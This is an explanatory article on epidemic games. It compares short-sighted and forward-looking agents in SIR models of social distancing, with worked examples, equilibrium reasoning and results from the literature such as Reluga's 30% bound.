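# Short-Sighted and Forward-Looking Agents in Epidemic Games

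## How epidemic games model the choice to keep one's distance

An epidemic game is a mathematical model in which people choose how much contact to have with others while an infectious disease spreads. Contact brings income and company, but also a risk of infection that rises with the number of infected people. The model combines equations for the spread of the disease with a rule for how people choose. Economists and epidemiologists use such models to work out how much people would protect themselves without being ordered to, and how their caution would change the epidemic.

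Suppose a person in an American city is invited to dinner with eight friends in mid-March 2020. To judge the risk, she needs to know how likely it is that a guest has the virus, how easily it spreads across a table, and how bad the illness would be. All of these except the course of the illness are facts about the present, but they were hard to find out in March 2020. *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 and the first COVID-19 wave* estimates that testing had detected about 9 in every 1,000 US infections by 8 March, with a 90% interval from 1 to 35. *Estimating the undetected emergence of COVID-19 in the US* (Javan, Fox and Meyers, 2023) estimates that counties with only one reported case by 16 March had, on average, a 71% chance of an undetected local epidemic.

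She might also think about the coming year. If she is likely to catch the virus sooner or later, skipping the dinner may only postpone her infection by some weeks. If infections will soon fall, or a vaccine will arrive, she may avoid infection altogether by staying at home now. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), published on 16 March, gave a forecast of this kind. It predicted that 81% of the British and American populations would catch the virus, with daily deaths peaking after about three months, if governments took no control measures and people did not voluntarily change their behaviour. A year later, according to *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 infections from deaths, confirmed cases, tests, and random surveys*, about 19.7% of Americans had caught it. Ferguson and colleagues had called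 their no-response scenario unlikely, and it did not come about, so the gap is not simply a forecasting error. But it does show how hard it would have been for her to forecast her own year, since she would have had to predict the conduct of governments and of some 330 million other people.

### The spread of the disease

Most epidemic games build on the SIR model, which Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927. It divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people and tracks the flows between the three groups. In the version that Fukuda, Kos and Wolf (2021), in *Epidemics with Behavior*, use, one extra term, ε, stands for behaviour:

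dS/dt = −βεIS

dI/dt = βεIS − γI

dR/dt = γI

S, I and R are the shares of the population in each group, and they add up to one. I, the share infected at a given moment, is the prevalence of the disease. The left-hand side of each line is how fast a share changes. The transmission rate β combines how often people meet in normal life with how readily the infection passes when they do. If γ is the recovery rate per day, an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. Exposure, ε, is 1 when susceptible people live normally and 0 when they isolate completely. Distancing is the exposure they give up, 1 − ε.

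The term βεIS comes from the assumption that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. A share I of the people whom a susceptible person meets is infected, so her daily risk of infection is βεI. Multiplying this risk by S, the share of people still susceptible, gives the flow of new infections from S to I. Infected people recover at the rate γI and enter R, where they stay because immunity is permanent in this version of the model. Fukuda and colleagues also assume that infected people keep their usual contacts. If infected people cut their contacts by a constant fraction, that would only rescale β.

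The reproduction number is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. With no immunity and no change in behaviour it equals R0 = β/γ, because an infected person causes β new infections per day for 1/γ days. Later in the epidemic it is βεS/γ, where ε is exposure as a fraction of its normal level and S is the susceptible share of the population. Prevalence rises when this number is above one and falls when it is below. Carnehl, Fukuda and Kos (2023), in *Time-varying Cost of Distancing*, choose values to fit the onset of COVID-19, with an average infection lasting seven days and β about 0.44 per day, which makes R0 equal to 3.1. At the start, when nearly everyone is susceptible, infections fall only if people cut their exposure below about 0.32 of normal. Once 68% of people are immune, which is the herd immunity threshold 1 − 1/R0, infections fall even if everybody lives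 normally. If nobody ever changed their behaviour, prevalence would peak at 1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0, or about 31%, and roughly 95% of people would catch the disease before it died out.

These last figures assume that people go out as much at the height of an epidemic as when the disease is barely present. An epidemic game instead derives ε from people's own interests.

### Why the choice is a game

The dinner guest controls her own exposure, e, as distinct from the average, ε. Her daily risk is βeI, but prevalence, I, depends on what everybody else has been doing, and they face the same kind of choice. Reluga (2010), in *Game Theory of Social Distancing in Response to an Epidemic*, treats this as a population game, in which a person's payoff depends on their own strategy and on the population's average strategy. In a city of a million, one person who isolates completely lowers average exposure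 by about a millionth. She therefore takes the epidemic's trajectory as given, much as a shopper takes prices as given even though all shoppers together set them. Staying at home changes her own chance of catching the disease, but it doesn't end the epidemic sooner or change anyone else's plans.

Modellers solve the game by looking for a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. If U(e, ε) is the expected payoff of a person who follows the exposure plan e while everyone else follows ε, then ε is an equilibrium when U(e, ε) ≤ U(ε, ε) for every alternative plan e. In equilibrium, the epidemic follows the trajectory that results when everyone follows ε, and no single person can find a better plan against that trajectory.

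In equilibrium, people choose a level of contact at which a little more would bring each of them as much extra risk as extra benefit. This level lies between ignoring the disease and isolating fully. Neither extreme is an equilibrium, because someone would do better by acting differently. If everyone ignored the disease, prevalence would approach 31%, and anyone who feared the illness enough would do better to stay at home. If everyone isolated fully for months, infections would fall to almost nothing, and a person could go out to dinner at almost no risk.

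Self-interested distancing can make an epidemic much less severe. In *Behavioral patterns and mean-field games in epidemiological models*, Buckley and Vladimirsky (2025) simulate 100 days of an epidemic with an R0 of 4.5, starting with 0.5% of people infected. If nobody responds to the disease, prevalence peaks at 49.6% and 2.08% of the population dies. If everyone follows a selfish equilibrium plan, which gives no weight to other people's health, prevalence peaks at 27% and 1.42% of the population dies.

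A person who stays at home bears the full burden of doing so, but part of the benefit goes to the people she would otherwise have infected, and to those they would have infected in turn. Each person ignores this benefit to others when deciding, so people distance less in equilibrium than would be best for the group as a whole.

Economists call this missing benefit an externality, and estimates of its size differ a good deal. Farboodi, Jarosch and Shimer (2021), in *Internal and External Effects of Social Distancing in a Pandemic*, fit a model to COVID-19 in the United States and put the expected cost of the disease at $12,700 per person in equilibrium and $8,100 under the best possible policy. That policy saves lives but requires more distancing, which begins at once and lasts. Reluga's preliminary calculations show an appreciable gap between the equilibrium and the community's best plan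 only for a narrow range of reproduction numbers. *Nash SIR* (2020) describes a model in which people also lose when others withdraw from economic life. In that model the externality is negative very early on, when infection is rare, because other people's distancing harms a person economically more than it benefits her health.

### Present prevalence or the whole trajectory

Before the equations can be solved, a modeller also has to decide what a person counts as a gain. The person could weigh the pleasure of one dinner against the risk of that dinner alone, or choose each evening's plans as part of a plan for the year.

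A myopic agent chooses how much to distance by maximising her present payoff. She weighs the cost of distancing against the chance of catching the disease now, multiplied by an infection cost that is usually a fixed number. As long as transmission and the cost of distancing stay the same, she needs to track only current prevalence. The infection cost may well include weeks of illness and a risk of death, so she does take some future harm into account, but she ignores how the epidemic will develop and what she will do later. An agent with a discount factor of zero is even more short-sighted and gives no weight to anything after the current period, including the later course of an infection caught now.

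A forward-looking agent chooses how much to distance to maximise her expected total payoff up to a distant date. For her, the loss from infection is the difference between the continuation values of being healthy and being infected, meaning the payoffs she can expect from now on in each state. This difference changes as the epidemic does. Staying healthy today is worth more if the danger will soon pass than if she faces a year of isolation with a good chance of infection at the end of it. She therefore needs to forecast prevalence at every later date. Since later prevalence depends on how much contact people will have, she must also forecast everyone else's behaviour, while they forecast the behaviour of people like her.

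Nash equilibrium resolves this circularity by assuming that everybody holds the same forecast and acts on it, and that the result is the epidemic they forecast. With myopic agents, a modeller can start from the first day and step forward, because today's prevalence determines today's exposure, which determines tomorrow's prevalence. This does not work with forward-looking agents, because today's exposure depends on days that the modeller has not yet computed. The modeller knows how many people are infected at the start, but knows the value of being healthy or ill only at the end, and must find a path that fits both. Buckley and Vladimirsky begin with the epidemic that normal contact would produce and compute one person's best response to it. They give this first guess to a numerical solver, which adjusts behaviour and epidemic together until they are consistent with each other.

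Both assumptions date from the early years of the field. In Reluga's 2010 model, agents plan ahead, up to the arrival of a vaccine or the natural end of the epidemic, while Chen's 2012 model has a fixed infection cost. COVID-19 then led to many models of both kinds.

Forward-looking agents must know other people's priorities and risks, predict how everyone's plans will shape the epidemic, and stick to their own plan throughout. Buckley and Vladimirsky, who use such agents, write that this idealised description is "hardly fitting for most humans". Carnehl and colleagues prefer myopic agents, partly because the mathematics is easier and partly because people who find an epidemic hard to predict may simply respond to its current state. The second reason, a claim about behaviour, is open to doubt because even the current state was unclear in March 2020, as the testing figures show. A myopic diner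 would also have had to guess then, though only at one number rather than a year of them.

### What depends on the assumption

The height of the peak determines whether hospitals can cope. Fukuda and colleagues recall that in northern Italy in March 2020, the health system was under such pressure that some pneumonia patients went untreated. Myopic and forward-looking agents can choose different exposure when facing the same prevalence on the same day, and small differences before the peak compound. Whether myopic agents take less care depends on the infection cost that the modeller gives them. *Behavioral epidemiology* (2022) reports a model in which people look as far ahead as the government does. When the modellers rerun it with agents whose discount factor is zero, people distance less, and infections and deaths rise. Carnehl and colleagues, however, fix their myopic agents' infection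 cost at the highest value possible for a forward-looking agent, and those agents distance more than forward-looking ones would. Anyone comparing two models therefore has to check the infection cost before attributing the difference to foresight.

Behaviour has less effect on the final number infected, at least without a vaccine. If people eventually return to normal life, the disease can die out for good only after enough of them have become immune. With an R0 of 3.1, at least 68% of people must be infected, compared with about 95% if nobody ever distances. People's behaviour determines where in that range the total falls, but a brief period of early caution that only delays infections may barely change it.

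A vaccine changes this, because people who delay infection long enough may never catch the disease. Reluga compares epidemics in which a vaccine reaches everyone on a known date and finds that people start distancing earlier when that date is earlier. If the vaccine comes soon enough, they keep their distance until the day of vaccination. A myopic agent with a fixed infection cost does not respond to news of a vaccine six months away, because the news changes neither the current prevalence nor the current cost of staying in.

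When a government announces that restaurants will close or reopen next month, forward-looking people may change their behaviour that day, while myopic people wait until the change happens. The assumption about foresight also affects how strict the best policy appears. In *Behavioral epidemiology*, the government imposes a stricter lockdown on myopic agents, whose discount factor is zero, because it expects them to distance less voluntarily. Infections and deaths still end up higher than with forward-looking agents.

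## Agents who maximise the payoff of the moment

If people respond only to present conditions, a modeller can write their behaviour as a formula in current prevalence. Fukuda and colleagues derive a simple one. At each moment, a susceptible person chooses her exposure e, between 0 and 1, to maximise

π − (c/2)(1 − e)² − βIeη

Here π is the payoff from normal life. The second term is the loss from distancing, where c measures how much she dislikes it. The third is her current risk of infection, βIe, multiplied by η, the fixed loss from infection.

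If she goes out slightly more, her cost of distancing falls at the rate c(1 − e), while her expected loss from infection rises at the rate βηI. At the best choice the two are equal, so 1 − e = βηI/c. Everyone faces the same problem and chooses the same exposure, which makes the average

ε = max(0, 1 − βηI/c)

Distancing is therefore proportional to prevalence, until people isolate completely at a prevalence of c/(βη). Because the distancing term is squared, the first few cancelled outings lower the payoff very little, so people take at least a little care whenever anyone is infected. Infected people go out as usual in this model, so a susceptible person's risk from going out depends only on how many people are infected, and they don't need to guess what others will do today.

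### A worked example

Suppose β is 0.3 and γ is 0.1 per day, so that R0 is 3 and an infection lasts ten days on average. Let c be 1 and η be 50. A day of full isolation then lowers a person's payoff by 0.5, and catching the disease lowers it by as much as 100 such days. Since βη/c is 15, people give up 15% of their normal exposure for each percentage point of prevalence.

At 1% prevalence, a person who lives normally faces a 0.3% daily risk of infection, an expected loss of 0.15. Reducing her exposure to 0.85 avoids 0.0225 of that loss, at a distancing cost of about 0.011. Reducing it to 0.80 would avoid 0.03 at a cost of 0.02, leaving her slightly worse off than at 0.85.

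| Prevalence | Exposure | Reproduction number while nearly everyone is susceptible |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1% | 0.85 | 2.55 |
| 2% | 0.70 | 2.10 |
| 3% | 0.55 | 1.65 |
| 4% | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| 4.4% | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 6.7% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If almost everyone is still susceptible, infections stop growing when exposure falls to a third of normal, which happens at about 4.4% prevalence. In the full solution, some people have become immune by then, so prevalence peaks slightly lower, at about 4.1%, with 86% of people still susceptible. If nobody changed their behaviour, prevalence would peak at about 30%, and only a third of people would still be susceptible at the peak.

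After the peak, infections fall slowly, because people go out more as the danger recedes. Prevalence is still about 3.6% when 30% of the population has caught the disease. By the end about 72% have caught it, compared with 94% if nobody ever distances.

These figures depend heavily on the infection cost. Carnehl and colleagues use a much higher one for COVID-19. They set c at 2, so that a day of full isolation costs 1, and η at about 2,762, equivalent to more than seven years of full isolation. With their R0 of 3.1, the formula implies that infections stop growing at a prevalence of about 0.11%. If 19.7% of Americans caught the virus in about a year, and each infection lasted seven days, average prevalence was about 0.4%. The model's agents are therefore more cautious than Americans were on average, even though American governments also restricted contact.

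### The future of an infection and the future of the epidemic

Myopic agents ignore the future of the epidemic but not that of an infection, since η includes harm that comes later. McAdams and Day (2024), in *The Political Economy of Epidemic Management*, show how a modeller can build up such a number. In their model, infected people have no symptoms at first. They fall ill at the rate σ per day or recover at the rate γ without ever falling ill, so the chance of illness is σ/(γ + σ). An illness lasts 1/γ days on average and costs d per day. The expected harm from an infection is therefore

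H = dσ/(γ(γ + σ))

If σ and γ are both 0.1 and d is 10, H is 50, as in the example above. McAdams and Day call their agents myopic, yet these agents give full weight to an illness that may begin days after infection and last ten more days.

Myopic agents assign infection a fixed cost, so they are equally averse to it whether prevalence is about to collapse or they are almost certain to catch the disease next month. Carnehl and colleagues therefore describe a constant infection cost as "akin to assuming that the individuals are myopic".

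A zero-discount-factor agent also ignores the later course of the illness. Suppose that illness begins at once and lowers her payoff by 5 per day for an average of ten days, again a total of 50. If she instead discounts future harm at the rate ρ per day, the infection cost is 5/(ρ + 0.1), which is 25 when ρ is 0.1 and 5 when ρ is 0.9. At 1% prevalence she would then choose an exposure of 0.925 or 0.985, instead of 0.85. As ρ grows without limit, the infection cost falls to zero and she lives normally. Fukuda and colleagues also describe a version of their model in which infection lowers a person's payoff over time, and their upper limit on the infection cost falls to zero in the same way.

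The result is different if the modeller charges the whole cost at the moment of infection. In *Behavioral epidemiology*, an infection carries a one-off cost, calibrated at about a year and a half of wages, so an agent with a discount factor of zero still has good reason to avoid infection. *Virus Dynamics with Behavioral Responses* (Dasaratha, 2022) uses the same timing in an extension with forward-looking agents, so an infinitely impatient agent behaves exactly like a myopic one. An agent with a discount factor of zero can therefore be very cautious or not cautious at all, depending on when the cost is charged.

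### When people do not know whether they are infected

Fukuda and colleagues assume that everyone knows their own state of health. In Dasaratha's main model, people learn that they have had the disease only when they recover. Until then they may be susceptible, or infected and spreading the virus without symptoms. Someone who has not yet recovered assigns probability S/(S + I) to being susceptible.

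She chooses a level of activity, q, which gives her a payoff of q − aq². Without the disease she would choose 1/(2a). She meets infected people at a rate that depends on her own activity, on theirs and on their number. If β is the chance of transmission at a meeting and C is the infection cost, her expected loss is Cβ multiplied by her own activity, by other people's activity and by SI/(S + I). When everyone in her position chooses the same activity, the best choice is

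q = 1/(2a + X), where X = CβSI/(S + I)

X measures how strongly the disease discourages activity. It rises with prevalence as long as fewer people are infected than susceptible.

New infections occur at the rate βq²SI, since each one requires a susceptible person and an infected person to be active. Holding the number of recovered people fixed, this rate is proportional to X/(2a + X)², which grows until X reaches 2a and then shrinks. Beyond that point, people respond to a rise in prevalence by cutting their activity so much that new infections fall. Dasaratha calls X > 2a the high infection risk condition. When X equals 2a, activity is 1/(4a), half its normal level, so the condition holds exactly when people have cut their activity by more than half. If X then doubles to 4a, activity falls from a half to a third of normal, and new infections fall by 11%.

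The same condition determines whether some health measures backfire at that moment. When it holds, a small reduction in the chance of transmission increases the rate of new infections, because people respond by going out more. A treatment that makes the disease slightly less harmful also increases the total harm from new infections. These effects are most likely near the peak of a severe epidemic. When prevalence is low, a lower chance of transmission reduces infections.

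Whether real epidemics reach this point depends on how contagious the disease is. Dasaratha sets the infection cost equal to the payoff from six months of normal activity and assumes that infections last 14 days on average. With an R0 of 2.5, an estimate for the original strain of COVID-19, the condition never holds. With an R0 of 7, an estimate for the delta variant, it holds near the peak and for some time afterwards. The pattern is the same when the infection cost is between three and twelve months of normal activity.

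In Dasaratha's model, the past can still affect myopic people through their beliefs. When infection is much more dangerous for the old than for the young, older people may stop going out altogether. If they do, they return only once prevalence among the young is lower than it was when they stopped. After a long period at home without falling ill, they are more confident that they have never had the disease, so they have more to lose by going out.

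### What modellers can prove about myopic agents

McAdams and Day point out that myopic agents keep the mathematics simple enough for a modeller to include more complicated biology, such as infection without symptoms. The obvious disadvantage, they write, is that these agents do not maximise their welfare over a lifetime. They consider it unclear whether myopic or forward-looking agents are closer to real people.

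Fukuda and colleagues prove that when costs are constant, there is only one equilibrium and prevalence has at most one peak. Suppose prevalence had been falling and was about to rise again. At the turning point, prevalence would be momentarily constant, and so would exposure, which depends only on prevalence. But the number of susceptible people would still be shrinking, which would push new infections down. The turning point would therefore have to be a peak, and prevalence cannot have two peaks without a trough between them.

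They also prove that the peak can rise when the disease becomes less transmissible. In the worked example, prevalence peaks at about 4.1% when β is 0.3. When β is 0.4, people are more careful at every level of prevalence, and prevalence peaks below 3.75%. A measure that reduced β from 0.4 to 0.3, such as better masks, would therefore raise the peak. It would still reduce the total number of people who catch the disease, because behaviour matters less as the epidemic fades and people return to normal life.

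At very high values of β, people may distance so much that an epidemic never takes off. In the worked example, if 1% of people are infected at the start and β is above about 1.9, prevalence falls from the first day.

Fukuda and colleagues treat closing restaurants, by contrast, as a reduction in c, since people who stay at home then miss less. If infections were growing, this always lowers the peak, because people distance more and aren't tempted out by safer contacts. They stress that a higher peak after a fall in β is only a possibility, and cite evidence that mask mandates reduced COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States.

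In real life, people may also grow tired of distancing. Carnehl and colleagues represent this by letting c rise with past distancing:

c(t) = c₀ + k∫₀ᵗ e^(−r(t−τ))(1 − ε(τ))dτ

The constant k determines how quickly fatigue builds up, and r how quickly it fades. The paper proves that fatigue of this kind cannot cause a second wave on its own. For infections to start rising again, the cost of distancing would have to increase very quickly while prevalence was low or falling. But people distance less as prevalence falls, so their fatigue grows more slowly or begins to fade.

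Fatigue makes the first wave worse. In one simulation, people begin to go out more on day 62, although prevalence keeps rising until day 96. The peak is higher than it would be without fatigue and comes no earlier.

A second wave can start when the cost of distancing jumps suddenly, as it might during a major holiday or at the end of a lockdown. The jump need not be large, because the reproduction number stays close to one after the peak. In the worked example, once 30% of people have caught the disease, an increase of between 3% and 4% in c is enough to make infections grow again, though only slightly. Carnehl and colleagues also simulate a strict lockdown at the start of an epidemic. When it ends, people are already tired of distancing, and the second wave can be so large that more people catch the disease than without a lockdown.

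### Activities that are worth more in company

All these proofs assume that the pleasure of going out does not depend on who else goes. That may be true of a run in the park, but a dinner party is less enjoyable when few guests come. *Equilibrium Social Activity during an Epidemic* (McAdams, Song and Zou, 2022) studies what happens when activity is worth more if other people are active too. Carnehl and colleagues list this paper among models with myopic agents, but its agents are forward-looking and maximise their expected lifetime payoff.

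Nobody recovers from the disease, as with untreatable tuberculosis, and newborns keep replacing those who die. If the benefits of activity are purely private and the disease is severe enough, there is only one equilibrium. In it, everyone is active until prevalence reaches a certain level, after which just enough susceptible people stay at home to keep prevalence constant.

When activity has social benefits and the disease is severe, there are always many equilibria, because people have more reason to go out when they expect others to do so. In some of these equilibria, susceptible people alternate for ever between going out together and staying at home together, so prevalence keeps rising and falling. In one numerical example, about 90% of people are infected in the steady state, but only about 20% are infected in the long run in some oscillating equilibria. People are also better off in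 some oscillating equilibria than in the steady state, where a newborn's expected lifetime payoff is no higher than if she were never allowed to go out.

Social benefits matter for myopic agents as well. In an extension of Dasaratha's model, people cut their activity more sharply when others do the same, because there is less to go out for. His high infection risk condition then holds at lower levels of risk. In *Nash SIR*, other people's distancing also makes going out safer, so a person may respond by going out either more or less. Even so, there is only one symmetric equilibrium at each moment, given the state of the epidemic and the harm from exposure.

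### Choosing the best action and copying other people

Some models of short-sighted behaviour come from evolutionary game theory, where people copy one another instead of working out the best action. *Game theoretic modelling of infectious disease dynamics and intervention methods* (2019) describes imitation dynamics in which a person meets others and may adopt their strategy if it has brought them a higher payoff. In one such model of vaccination, people reconsider their choice between epidemic seasons, based on the last season's results. A myopic optimiser would instead compare the payoffs available now, including those from actions that nobody around her has tried.

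*Evolutionary Matrix-Game Dynamics Under Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations* (2020) cites experiments in which imitation led to selfish behaviour more often than myopic optimisation did, without making people more satisfied.

Glaubitz and Fu (2020), in *Oscillatory dynamics in the dilemma of social distancing*, apply imitation to an SIR epidemic. Susceptible people either isolate completely or live normally. If E is the share who isolate and Δ is the payoff from isolating minus the payoff from living normally, then

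dE/dt = ωE(1 − E)tanh(κΔ/2)

The parameter ω determines how quickly people reconsider, and κ how strongly they respond to a difference in payoffs. The term E(1 − E) appears because copying requires both someone to copy and someone to do the copying. If nobody isolates at the start, nobody ever will, however high prevalence becomes, whereas myopic optimisers would begin isolating at once.

This is a form of the replicator equation, which describes how successful strategies spread through a population. *Analysis of a Competitive Bivirus SIS Epidemic Model* (2026) points out that copying is only one of many ways of making decisions that lead to replicator equations. A modeller who uses such an equation is therefore not necessarily assuming that people imitate each other.

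The payoffs of Glaubitz and Fu's agents, like those of myopic optimisers, depend only on current prevalence and on fixed costs of distancing and infection. With a transmission rate β of 0.7, a distancing cost of 0.75 and an infection cost of 50, isolating and living normally have equal payoffs when prevalence is about 2.2%. If people adjusted perfectly, prevalence would stay at that level until the population reached herd immunity, and then fall. With a recovery rate γ of 0.4, about 57% of people would eventually catch the disease, compared with 71% if nobody distanced.

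When people copy one another gradually, prevalence can rise and fall in waves around 2.2%. Many people are still living normally when it passes that level, so it keeps rising. Infections fall once isolation is common, but people take time to abandon it. When enough of them have, infections grow again. The waves become smaller and stop when enough people are immune.

These waves do not require a jump in costs. Dasaratha likewise notes that prevalence can have several peaks if people respond to it with a delay. The proof of a single peak therefore depends on people being myopic and adjusting immediately, so repeated waves in a real epidemic would not show that people were planning ahead.

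Slow copying can even reduce total infections. If many people are still isolating when the population reaches herd immunity, fewer people are infected at that point, and the epidemic dies out with fewer further cases than under perfect adjustment.

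## Agents who plan over the whole epidemic

A person who plans ahead weighs the cost of distancing against the risk of infection, as a myopic person does, but for her the infection cost is not a fixed number. If she catches the disease today, she loses η, the harm of the illness, and is then immune. If she avoids it today, she may still catch it next month, or have to spend the spring at home to escape it. Let L(t) be the total loss she can expect from date t onwards if she is still susceptible then, counting later illness and later distancing together. Avoiding infection at date t is therefore worth only

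η − L(t)

This is the gap between two continuation values. Compared with a life without the disease, a susceptible person can expect −L(t) from now on, and a newly infected person −η. If distancing costs the same as in Fukuda and colleagues' model, her best exposure follows from the myopic formula, with the gap in place of η:

1 − e = βI(η − L)/c

A myopic agent is the special case in which L is always zero. The gap can never exceed η, because L is never negative. It also cannot fall below zero, because an agent could always live normally and would then suffer at most one infection.

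In *Economic epidemiology in the wake of Covid-19*, McAdams (2020) works out both values for a disease that costs a sick person s per day. With a recovery rate γ and an interest rate r, an infection costs s/(r + γ) whenever it happens. With s = 5, γ = 0.1 and no interest, this gives the infection cost of 50 in the earlier worked example.

A susceptible person's prospects, by contrast, change during the epidemic. When people discount the future, L rises as the wave of infections approaches and falls as it passes. Without discounting, L can only fall, because each day she stays healthy leaves less risk ahead of her. In that case the gap keeps growing, so people distance more at the same prevalence late in the epidemic than at the start.

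This affects the shape of the epidemic. Suppose people can only isolate completely, at a cost of k per day, or live normally. They isolate when βI(η − L) is greater than k. In the middle of the epidemic, some isolate and others don't, so both choices must be equally good and βI(η − L) must equal k. As L falls and the gap grows, prevalence has to fall too. Prevalence would stay constant if the infection cost were fixed. Toxvaerd wrote in 2020 that prevalence also stays constant with forward-looking agents, but McAdams reports that the two have since confirmed this was an error.

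### The fatalism effect

Suppose a person who avoids infection today will catch the disease later with probability p. Suppose also that the delay makes no difference to her and that she will bear no cost of distancing later. If she is infected now, she loses η. If she isn't, she can expect to lose pη. Avoiding infection today therefore saves her only

η − pη = (1 − p)η

This is the fatalism effect: the more likely she is to catch the disease anyway, the less reason she has to avoid it now.

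In the worked example, where η is 50, myopic agents give up 15% of their normal exposure for each percentage point of prevalence. While nearly everyone is susceptible, infections stop growing once exposure falls to a third of normal, which happens at a prevalence of about 4.4%. If p is 0.5, avoiding infection is worth 25 instead of 50, so forward-looking agents give up only 7.5% per percentage point, and growth stops at about 8.9%. If p were 0.9, the same calculation would give 44%. An epidemic in which nobody distances peaks at 30%, so growing immunity would end the rise before prevalence reached 44%.

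In an equilibrium, p has to match the epidemic that people's behaviour produces. With an R0 of 3 and no distancing, about 6% of people never catch the disease, so p starts at 0.94. It falls to about 0.82 at the peak, when a third of the population is still susceptible, and to about 0.4 once only a tenth is susceptible. Unless people expect a vaccine, a p of 0.5 is too low for the start of such an epidemic, because even with distancing at least two thirds of the population must eventually catch the disease.

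The simple formula leaves out two effects that work in opposite directions. Distancing later is a burden, which makes staying healthy now less valuable. Delaying infection may also be useful in itself, for example because treatment improves. If p is 0.5 and a later infection would do only half as much harm, avoiding infection today is worth 37.5 instead of 25.

Fatalism can also lead identical people to behave differently. Kordonis, Lagos and Papavassilopoulos (2021), in *Dynamic Games of Social Distancing during an Epidemic*, study people who do not know whether they have caught the disease and who value other people's company. A susceptible person's chance of escaping infection is e^(−A), where A is her total risk over all periods. Extra risk therefore matters less to someone who already plans to take a lot, so one person may find it best to be careful while her identical neighbour finds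 it best to go out. Kordonis and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists, and that if two identical people choose different plans, one goes out at least as much as the other in every period.

### Solving the epidemic from both ends

To find L, we work backward from the last day of the epidemic. Suppose the person in the worked example expects prevalence to stay at 1% until a free and perfect vaccine protects everyone in 100 days. On the day of vaccination, L is zero. One day earlier it is about 0.14, which combines a small risk of illness with a small loss from distancing. Adding each earlier day's expected loss in the same way gives an L of about 12.2 today. Avoiding infection is therefore worth about 37.8 to her, and she gives up 11% of her normal exposure instead of 15%.

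But if everyone cut their exposure by only 11%, each infected person would infect about 2.7 others, and prevalence would not stay at 1%. Her plan was the best response to her forecast, but the forecast was wrong. A modeller can correct it by repeating a calculation:

1. Guess everyone's exposure on every future date.
2. Start from today's numbers of susceptible and infected people, and solve the SIR equations forward to find prevalence on each date.
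3. Start from the final date, where L has a known value, and solve for L backward, using that prevalence.
4. Use prevalence and L to find a person's best exposure on each date.
5. If this differs from the guess, adjust the guess and return to the second step.

When the best exposure matches the guess, the modeller has found a Nash equilibrium.

A game with this structure is a mean-field game. It has so many players that each responds only to the population's average behaviour (the "mean field", a term from physics) and has no noticeable effect on it. The modeller can therefore find one person's best plan instead of tracking how millions of people respond to one another.

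Schnyder, Molina and colleagues apply this forward-backward method to a disease with an R0 of 4 in *Rational social distancing in epidemics with uncertain vaccination timing* (2023). They measure time in disease generations, each as long as an average infection. In their example, an infection is as bad as 25 generations of full isolation. The epidemic lasts about ten generations if nobody distances, and about 50 in equilibrium without a vaccine. For one way of measuring the harms of infection and distancing, *Understanding Nash epidemics* (Schnyder, Molina and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact solution that needs no repeated guessing.

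### Reluga's game

In Reluga's 2010 game, a person can lower her risk of infection by spending money, time or convenience on distancing. If she spends a share *a* of the infection cost per disease generation, her risk falls to 1/(1 + *ma*) of its normal level, where *m* is the efficiency of distancing, according to *Game-Theoretic Frameworks for Epidemic Spreading and Human Decision Making* (2021). When *m* is 10, spending a tenth of the infection cost per generation halves the risk, and each further reduction of the same size takes more spending than the last.

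Everyone in the model is identical, meets others at random, knows her own state of health and gives future losses the same weight as present ones. People count only the direct losses from illness and distancing. If there is a vaccine, it is free and perfect, and it reaches every susceptible person on a date everyone knows from the start.

Let h be the rate at which a person living normally would catch the disease, per generation, and let g be the gap in value between being susceptible and being infected, as a share of the infection cost. The first small amount spent on distancing brings a benefit of mhg per unit spent. If mhg is at most 1, she does not distance. Otherwise she spends just enough to reduce her risk to 1/√(mhg) of its normal level.

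If m is 10, R0 is 3 and avoiding infection is worth half the full cost of becoming infected, an agent starts to distance when prevalence passes about 6.7%. Unlike in the worked example, even the first cancelled outing has a real cost, so nobody distances at the beginning or end of an epidemic, when few people are infected.

In some epidemics, nobody ever distances, because distancing is too inefficient or R0 is too close to one. To find the boundary from Reluga's equations, one can assume that nobody distances, so that g is the chance of never catching the disease, and look for the moment when hg is largest. With an R0 of 1.5, people distance at some point only if m is above about 16. The threshold is about 6.9 when R0 is 2 and 3.8 when it is 3, and it never falls below about 2.7, however contagious the disease is. Since m is also an upper limit on how many generations a person can isolate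 before isolation becomes worse than the illness, nobody would distance to avoid an illness that is less bad than 2.7 generations of isolation.

Reluga's best-known result is that, without a vaccine or other intervention, distancing never saves more than 30% of the infection cost per person, because enough people must still become immune for the epidemic to end. With an R0 of 2, about 80% of people catch the disease if nobody distances, and at least 50% must catch it even with distancing. Distancing could therefore spare at most 30% of the population, even if it cost almost nothing. This maximum falls to about 27% when R0 is 3 and 19% when R0 is 5, which is why distancing helps most when R0 is around 2.

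McAdams describes this result as a reduction of at most 30% in the overall harm of the epidemic, which is not quite accurate. If infections fall from 80% to 50% of the population, the total harm from infections falls by more than a third.

Reluga's result contrasts with a simulation of a smallpox attack on a city of a million. Over 966,000 people catch the disease if nobody responds, but only 306 do if people quickly change their behaviour enough to cut transmission by 90%. The simulated people stay cautious, whereas Reluga's agents return to normal life as soon as their own risk no longer justifies the caution.

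Reluga lists several limits of his model. It ignores ways of reducing contact that require no sacrifice, and the damage that distancing may do to the economy, including to vaccine distribution. It also assumes random mixing, which tends to make epidemics spread faster than they do through real networks of friends and colleagues. He did not prove that his game has only one equilibrium, though his calculations suggested it.

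### A vaccine that arrives on a known date

On the day before a perfect vaccine arrives, L is almost zero, because a susceptible person will soon be safe and able to stop distancing. Avoiding infection is then worth nearly the full η, so people in Reluga's model keep their distance until the day of vaccination if the vaccine comes early enough.

McAdams points out that a perfect treatment has the opposite effect just before it arrives. In the worked example, with a cure due tomorrow, a person can expect to lose less than 5 instead of 50 if she is infected today, so she has little reason to stay at home.

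The vaccine's arrival date also determines how much of the infection cost people can save. In one of Reluga's examples, where R0 is 3 and m is 20, each person saves 50% if the vaccine arrives 8.6 generations after the start and 80% if it arrives after 6.5. For a disease that lasts ten days, those dates are three weeks apart. *Game-Theoretic Frameworks for Epidemic Spreading and Human Decision Making* attributes these savings to distancing, but some must come from the vaccine itself, which would prevent some infections even if nobody had distanced.

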